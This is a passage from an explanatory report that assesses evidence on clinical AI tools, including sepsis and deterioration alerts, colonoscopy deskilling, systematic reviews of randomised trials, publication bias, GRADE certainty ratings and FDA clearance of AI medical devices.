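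Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower. The raw odds fell by 24%, so the patients treated later were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. An 18% fall in the odds lowers the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

Extra visits by the team can hardly explain all of that benefit. About 12 more stays in every 100 included a call to the team. If those patients had the average 23.1% risk of death, fewer than three of the 12 would have died without a visit, but the adjusted estimate is 3.3 deaths averted per 100 stays. The extra patients may have been much sicker than average, or the team may have reached some patients earlier than it otherwise would have. Other changes at the hospitals may also have helped.

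There were several such changes. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group was preparing the alerts while it was close to finishing its move to Epic's record system, due in October 2024. Staff take time to learn a new record system, so care may improve over the following year even without the alerts. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 news item from a nurse leaders' organisation, adds that the group had introduced a sepsis alert and a process for reviewing deaths. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm," and the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the pages to the team.

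### The score or the team

A hospital group could separate the effect of the score from that of the response team by giving every ward a team and only some wards the score. The New Jersey study did not do this, but studies elsewhere provide some clues.

One hospital got a similar result without a learned model. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British district hospital where an electronic system began to relay abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%), a relative fall of 20%, about the same as the raw fall in New Jersey. This study also compared before and after, so it may overstate the benefit for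 the same reasons. But it suggests that much of the gain in New Jersey could come from sending a team promptly, whatever triggers the call.

When a patient's Epic score reached 65, Stanford Hospital alerted the patient's own nurse and doctor instead of sending a special team. The two then met and went through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above a cut-off with patients just below it. Patients whose scores peak at 64 are about as ill as those who reach 65, but they don't trigger the alert. A new sepsis programme or a quiet winter would affect both groups alike, so a sudden difference at the cut-off is probably due to the alert. Escalations in care, such as transfers to intensive care, were 10.4 percentage points less common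 just above the cut-off (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

This design deals with confounding much better than a before-and-after comparison. However, its estimate applies only to patients near the cut-off, and the true effect could be anything from very small to very large. The study also counted response team calls as harm, although the New Jersey hospitals wanted the team to see more patients. Stanford hoped that earlier attention would make such escalation unnecessary.

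Other hospitals have used fairer comparisons than before-and-after studies. At four units of the Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, software created alerts for 2,740 patients but sent them to staff for only some of those patients, so the researchers could identify similar patients in both groups. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports more escalation of care and fewer deaths where staff received the alerts. The units may still have differed in other ways.

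Kaiser Permanente, a US health care organisation, introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 21 Californian hospitals one after another between 2016 and 2019, with specially trained nurses to handle the warnings. Comparing hospitals that had started using the system with those that had not helps to separate its effect from general improvement over time. Mortality was 16% lower among the 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold while the system was running than among the 28,462 who reached it where the system was not yet running.

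All of these hospitals assigned someone to respond, so there is stronger evidence that a response helps than that a machine-learned score picks out patients better than abnormal vital signs do.

### Fewer deaths or a worse alert

In New Jersey, 23.1% of high-risk patients died before the change and 18.6% afterwards. If "high-risk" means a score above the cut-off, those percentages are also the alert's positive predictive value for death. An audit would then show the model becoming less accurate over the same period in which the researchers report that it saved lives. As in the earlier example of patients whom alerts spare from deterioration, preventing the predicted outcome lowers the alert's measured accuracy.

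Conversely, an alert that has only become less selective can look as if it saves lives. Suppose that 1,000 patients cross the cut-off in a year and 231 of them die. The hospital then trains nurses to record vital signs more often, and as a result another 200 patients briefly cross the cut-off, of whom 10 (5%) die. The death rate among flagged patients falls from 23.1% to 20.1% (241 of 1,200), although nobody has been saved.

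Flagging more patients can make deaths among flagged patients appear to fall. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the share of patients above the cut-off has risen, and by counting deaths among all inpatients. AONL's item reports that deaths across the New Jersey group fell by 20% in two years, so more frequent flagging is unlikely to explain everything. But by June 2024, when the fall was reported, COVID-19 was also killing fewer hospital patients.

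### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also look more accurate when doctors withdraw treatment from patients it predicts will die. In another invented example, a model sorts 200 intensive-care patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group of 100 each. If doctors ignore the model, 50 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients die.

| What doctors do for the high-risk group | High-risk deaths | Low-risk deaths | AUROC |
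|---|---|---|---|
| Treat them as before | 50 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Withdraw treatment early from some | 80 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Give extra care that works | 20 | 10 | 0.60 |

The model is the same in all three rows. Its AUROC is highest where 90 patients die and lowest where 30 die, so a hospital that judged it by AUROC would prefer the harmful use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns of this problem.

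A before-and-after study can reveal this harm by counting deaths if it includes patients whose treatment doctors decided to limit. In the British study, do-not-resuscitate orders rose from 99 to 135 after the alerts began, yet deaths fell, so the alerts probably did not cause many deaths in this way. The CONCERN trial, by contrast, left out patients who received such orders.

A cohort study like that of TREWS could hide harm caused by an alert. Suppose an alert flags a frail man with advanced cancer and leads his doctor to decide that treatment is hopeless. If the doctor leaves the alert unconfirmed and the man dies, the study counts his death among the slow responses. This makes quick responses look better, even though the alert contributed to his death.

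### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

Using AI software can also change how well clinicians work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study in medicine with direct evidence of a loss of skill from using AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89).

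The rate may have fallen because doctors learned to wait for the software's markers and searched the screen less. In an eye-tracking experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such software. However, the Polish study covered only a few months in one country, and a change of season or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the rate.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

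| | Before | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is still possible.

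The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss and perhaps the first a less careful search would overlook. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the figures for that group are less certain.

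If skills do decline, every later comparison of doctors with and without the software becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the Polish doctors, once used to the software, found adenomas in 28% of patients when they had it. A trial at that point would compare this with their 22.4% without it and show a clear gain, but the doctors would be doing no better than before the software arrived. In the Kenyan quality-improvement study, by contrast, clinical officers who used AI Consult made fewer mistakes even before the tool commented.

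### How these results compare with randomised trials

The studies of deployed alerts and the successful randomised trials report similar reductions in deaths. The estimates for TREWS, the Kaiser system and the New Jersey programme are between 16% and 19%, although New Jersey's is a reduction in the odds of death. Among the randomised trials, the reduction was 15% in SCREEN, 17% in the Taiwanese ECG trial, and larger in CONCERN than in any of the other studies.

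The studies of all six deployed alert systems described above found a benefit, while some randomised trials have not. For example, neither the trial of sepsis reminders nor the second Taiwanese ECG trial showed a fall in deaths.

Several biases probably make the deployed systems look better. Hospitals often evaluate their own programmes and have more reason to publish a success than a failure. A hospital may buy an alert after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. Care also improves for other reasons while the software is being installed, and a before-and-after study includes that whole improvement in the software's measured effect. But some of the advantage may be real, because Kaiser and the New Jersey group assigned trained staff to respond, whereas some trials left the use of a tool to busy clinicians.

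For colonoscopy software, by contrast, randomised trials have mostly found an increase in adenoma detection, but a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found no effect in routine practice. In Norway, only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Doctors who volunteer for a trial may pay closer attention to it than doctors who are given it in routine practice, and some of the Norwegian doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The randomised trials may therefore overstate the benefit a hospital will get from this software.

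## What systematic reviews of the trials add up to

Most randomised trials of medical AI report success, but reviewers repeatedly conclude that few show a benefit to patients. A trial succeeds when it reaches the goal its designers set, and few designers have chosen patients' health as that goal. A systematic review searches for every trial on a question using a method fixed in advance, and a meta-analysis also combines the results into one estimate. Reviews of ordinary computer reminders provide the baseline that AI tools have to improve on.

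### What ordinary reminders achieve

Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials of on-screen reminders and alerts, with 1.2 million patients. The software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In a typical comparison group, 39% of patients received that care, so about 45% would with the software.

Thirty of the trials reported clinical endpoints, such as controlled blood pressure, bleeding or death, and the median improvement in these was 0.3 percentage points. This figure and the one for recommended care come from partly different trials, but comparing them directly would mean that about 19 additional patients received recommended care for each additional patient whose endpoint improved.

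A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 percentage points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. Gains were about four points larger when clinicians could order the recommended step from within the alert. The team expected AI alerts to have the same limit as older ones, because clinicians may ignore an alert however good the algorithm is. They excluded software that reads images, so the limit may not apply to mammography.

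Reminders seldom contain medical knowledge that a well-informed clinician lacks. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System*, reviewed 106 trials of decision support built into health records, about half of them from the earlier review. In 84 trials, the software encouraged clinicians to follow existing guidelines. Of the 106 trials, 65 succeeded, further evidence that a tool can change care by prompting people to do what they already know they should. But only 46 trials included a clinical measure in their main outcome. Only six mentioned what other decision support the hospital was running, although clinicians may respond differently to their fiftieth alert of the day than to their first.

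### Four counts of successful AI trials

Two of the four reviews in the table are now mainly of historical interest. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (*Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, 2021) stopped searching in October 2020, before large language models reached clinics. Han, Acosta and colleagues (*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, 2024) stopped in November 2023. Ceccarelli and colleagues and Ong and colleagues both searched into 2026, though Ong and colleagues covered only heart and circulatory disease.

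The last column gives the number of trials that the reviewers judged to have a low risk of bias, meaning they found little in the design or conduct that could have distorted the result. Trials often got a worse rating because staff knew which patients the tool was being used for.

| Review | Trials | Reached their main goal | Low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (history) | 65 | 40 (62%) | 17 |
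| Han and colleagues (history) | 86 | 70 (81%) | Not assessed |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | 54 | 40 (74%) | 16 |
| Ong and colleagues (heart and circulation) | 31 | 22 (71%) | 7 |

These rows cannot be added together, because some trials appear in more than one review and the reviewers used different rules to classify results. A colonoscopy trial of 962 patients is a success in Zhou's count but a mixed result in Ceccarelli's. Han and colleagues counted a trial as a success if it showed that AI was no worse than the alternative, whereas Ceccarelli and colleagues called some such trials positive and others neutral.

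The best-known figure from these reviews is also misleading. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (Marwaha and Kvedar, 2022) reported from Zhou's review that AI prediction tools brought no benefit in nearly 40% of trials. That figure is correct for all 65 trials, but 37 of them tested traditional statistical formulas. Seven of the 28 trials of machine-learned tools (25%) found no benefit.

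The same review gives reason to distrust some of the successes. Machine-learned tools that did not use deep learning, the kind of AI used to read images, succeeded in every trial at high risk of bias but in only 25% of those at low risk. The published percentages imply that this 25% was one trial out of four, which is too few for a firm conclusion. Deep-learning tools did about as well in the low-risk trials as in the rest.

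### What the trials counted as success

In 46 of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, the main outcome concerned diagnosis, such as the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth. Colonoscopy and similar examinations were the most common subject, with 37 trials in gastroenterology. Han and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 21 colonoscopy trials, in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but not significantly more advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to turn into cancer.

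Only three of the 31 cardiovascular trials had a main outcome that Ong and colleagues class as a hard clinical endpoint. The Taiwanese trial of ECG alerts measured deaths. Another measured strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths among Chinese patients who had just had a stroke, and the third measured how often an irregular heart rhythm returned after a procedure to correct it. All three succeeded. The reviews therefore show that researchers have seldom measured health outcomes, not that AI fails when they do. But the three successes are weak evidence of benefit, since failed trials of the same kind may not have been published.

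Six other cardiovascular trials measured how long a task took, and AI shortened it in all six. Saving time is useful to a busy department, and it may help the patient in an emergency such as a stroke. But the table counts a shorter heart scan as one success, the same as a fall in deaths.

Some of the successful trials tested tools for patients rather than clinicians. Ceccarelli and colleagues classed 22 of their 54 trials as tests of chatbots and similar tools, most of which coach patients, for example to quit smoking or take their medicine. Nineteen of the 22 succeeded, although the reviewers rated only two of the 22 at low risk of bias. Without this group, the share of successful trials falls from 74% to about two-thirds.

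The results were more mixed for prediction and decision support, the tools closest to a sepsis alert. The review reports 11 successes among 15 such trials in one place and 10 among 14 in another. In one successful trial, of a tool for pneumonia in emergency departments, the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower, but the reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias. Other results were disappointing. With a tool meant to increase HPV vaccination, 2.3% of patients completed vaccination, compared with 2.2% without it. Another tool found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records as usual practice did, but clinicians accepted only 22% of its alerts, and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

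Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that decision support works when a hospital builds it into the way staff already work, and tends to fail when it interrupts them or adds another score to read. They acknowledge that they inferred this by comparing trials and that no trial tested it. Kwan's much larger collection of trials gives the idea little support. In it, alerts that interrupted clinicians achieved gains 3.2 points larger than alerts that did not, though the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 6.7).

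### Small trials, missing trials and easy comparisons

The typical trial in Han's review had 359 patients. Suppose a tool raises the share of patients who receive recommended care from 40% to 46%, about the average gain for reminders. With 180 patients in each group, a trial would reach statistical significance only if the measured gain were about 10 points, which would happen roughly one time in five. In those trials, the measured gain would be at least 1.7 times the real one, and the other four in five would look like failures.

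If journals published all five, a meta-analysis could average them and get close to the truth. But researchers and journals are more interested in the successful one. Suppose 100 teams run trials and 40 succeed, but only 36 of the successes and nine of the failures reach a journal. A reviewer would then find 45 trials with a success rate of 80%, close to Han's figure, although the true rate is 40%.

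Nobody knows how many failed AI trials have gone unpublished. Han and colleagues cite a search that found 627 AI trials on the US trial register, only nine of which could easily be identified as published. Many of the rest were probably still running, so the gap does not measure how many failures went unreported. Kwan and colleagues found that trials with fewer patients than the median reported gains 3.7 points larger than the others (0.2 to 7.3). This pattern would appear if small trials that failed went unpublished, but also if small trials were run in unusually enthusiastic clinics.

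Ong and colleagues did not run statistical tests for missing trials because those tests need about ten trials of the same outcome, and most of the review's pooled results came from two to four.

A trial can also succeed because its comparison group received very little. In 12 of Ceccarelli's 54 trials, the comparison was no intervention or a place on a waiting list. In one of them, office workers in Japan who used a chatbot for neck and back pain had 43 times the odds of improving compared with workers who got nothing. Such a trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of paying attention to people's pain. When the comparison was a person doing the same job, AI tended to do about as well. In a diabetes prevention programme, for example, 31.7% of participants reached the goal with an AI coach and 31.9% with a human one. An AI coach may therefore be useful to a clinic that cannot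 hire enough human coaches, even though patients' outcomes are no better.

### Pooled results and how certain they are

The most encouraging pooled result is for major cardiovascular events, which include heart attacks and deaths. Ong and colleagues combined three trials of decision support that analyses medical images. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 3.2% of patients with AI and 4.3% without it, a risk ratio of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96), or about 11 fewer per 1,000 patients.

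About 93% of those patients came from the trial of Chinese stroke patients, which had 21,603 participants. The other two trials tested software that uses heart scans to assess whether a narrowed artery is restricting blood flow. The pooled figure therefore mostly reflects the stroke trial, whose estimate was also 0.74.

Ong and colleagues point out that the result stops being statistically significant if any one of the three trials is left out. This is less serious than it sounds, because with only two trials their method widens the confidence interval so much that few real effects would reach significance. The stroke trial was significant by itself (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). A bigger weakness is that the evidence for fewer cardiovascular events depends on a single large trial in one country.

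The reviewers rated this result as low in certainty, using a standard scheme called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts with four points. It can lose points for five kinds of weakness:

- bias in the trials
- disagreement between them
- outcomes or patients that only indirectly match the question
- an imprecise estimate
- signs that trials are missing

Four points mean high certainty, three moderate, two low, and one or none very low. The result for cardiovascular events lost one point for possible bias and one for imprecision, because the interval runs from a 42% reduction in risk to a 4% reduction. That left it at low certainty, which means that the true effect may be very different from the estimate of 0.74. A hospital therefore can't treat that figure as settled, but it also can't conclude from the rating that the effect is small or absent.

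All of Ong's pooled results were of low or very low certainty. The estimate for heart failure detection lost a point for certainty because a diagnosis is only an indirect sign of better health. It also depended heavily on the AI stethoscope trial, in which clinicians hardly used the device. With that trial included, the results of the four trials varied widely and the pooled ratio was 1.22 (0.70 to 2.14). Without it, the other three trials had similar results and the ratio was 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85), on the edge of statistical significance. Both figures are useful, but neither describes a typical general practice.

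*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* reports a small gain in clinicians' accuracy. This 2026 meta-analysis combined five trials, mostly of software that reads chest images, and four took place in South Korea or Japan. Because the trials measured accuracy in different ways, the researchers expressed each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how much results usually vary. The average gain was 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362), which means an average clinician with AI would do better than about 57% of clinicians without it. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −0.24 to 0.60, so AI could lower accuracy in some settings.

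Even this modest estimate is doubtful. The researchers report a gain of 0.38 for the four deep-learning trials together and 0.02 for the fifth trial, which had only 58 doctors. A trial that small should hardly change the average, yet the average for all five is less than half of 0.38. The researchers also rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate after marking it down for two weaknesses, but it would be low under the scoring that Ong and colleagues used.

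In intensive care trials, decision support has improved care more often than patients' health. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten trials with about 100,000 patients, five of AI and five of other decision support. Eight trials improved at least one measure of care, such as following a protocol more closely, and two of those eight reported fewer deaths. Improving at least one measure is an easy standard to meet, because a useless tool tested on five unrelated measures has about a 23% chance of appearing to change one or more of them. The two trials with fewer deaths, one of a sepsis model and one of an early-warning system, deserve more weight than the other six, but most of the ten found no consistent effect on patients.

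### Where the trials took place and whom they described

A tool that works in one hospital may not work in another, so it matters how many hospitals and what kinds of patients the trials covered.

| | Han and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 86 | 31 |
| At a single centre | 54 (63%) | 13 (42%) |
| In a single country | 79 (92%) | 27 (87%) |
| In the United States | 27 | 11 |
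| In mainland China | 26 | 6 |
| Reported patients' race or ethnicity | 22 (26%) | 11 (35%) |

The cardiovascular trials more often ran at several centres, so their results are somewhat easier to apply elsewhere. The United States and China also had the most trials on Ceccarelli's list, with 17 and eight of the 54. Fewer than a quarter of the cardiovascular trials took place in low- and middle-income countries, so the Kenyan trial of AI Consult is unusual for its setting as well as its design.

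One university and three companies ran 24 of the 37 gastroenterology trials in Han's review. Doctors in those trials may know the software better than doctors at a hospital that buys it later. Results may also differ by country, even for simple reminders. In Kwan's review, trials in the United States reported gains 3.7 points larger than those in trials elsewhere, although the confidence interval for the difference starts at zero.

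Nearly all the trials reported patients' age and sex, but far fewer reported race or ethnicity, and none of the 13 cardiovascular trials in Asia did. Ong and colleagues think this may be because the populations of the four East Asian places studied are so similar. The omission matters more where a tool's accuracy could differ between groups, because readers can't check whether it did. None of the cardiovascular trials examined whether the model became less accurate over time, and about two-thirds followed patients for less than a year.

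### Trials and cleared devices

There are few trials compared with the number of products on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI-enabled device on the US Food and Drug Administration's list up to 5 December 2025.

| Devices | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
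| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Linked to a published paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated for outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not that patients do better. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices, but only three of the 34 devices with a registered trial. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and the main endpoint in 28 was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

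The count of three is probably too low. The team found trials through registration numbers on the agency's summary pages, so it would miss a later trial that a page does not mention. Han's review alone includes 47 randomised trials of company-developed systems, though some of those systems may not have US clearance. The team also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage of trials may be common to all medical devices.

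*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. FDA documents described a study for 368 of them, but only six of those studies were randomised trials. The documents gave patients' demographic characteristics for 31 devices. Even if each of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues found by late 2023 had tested a different one of these devices, about seven in eight would have had no trial.

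Not every device needs a trial. Han and colleagues point out that for software that reads X-rays or scans, researchers can have the same images read with and without AI, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison. This is a cheaper and often better way to measure accuracy. It doesn't work for colonoscopy, because doctors remove growths when they find them, so nobody can look for the same growths again. It also can't show what happens to patients after a scan, and for most of the 1,357 devices, no published trial has measured that.
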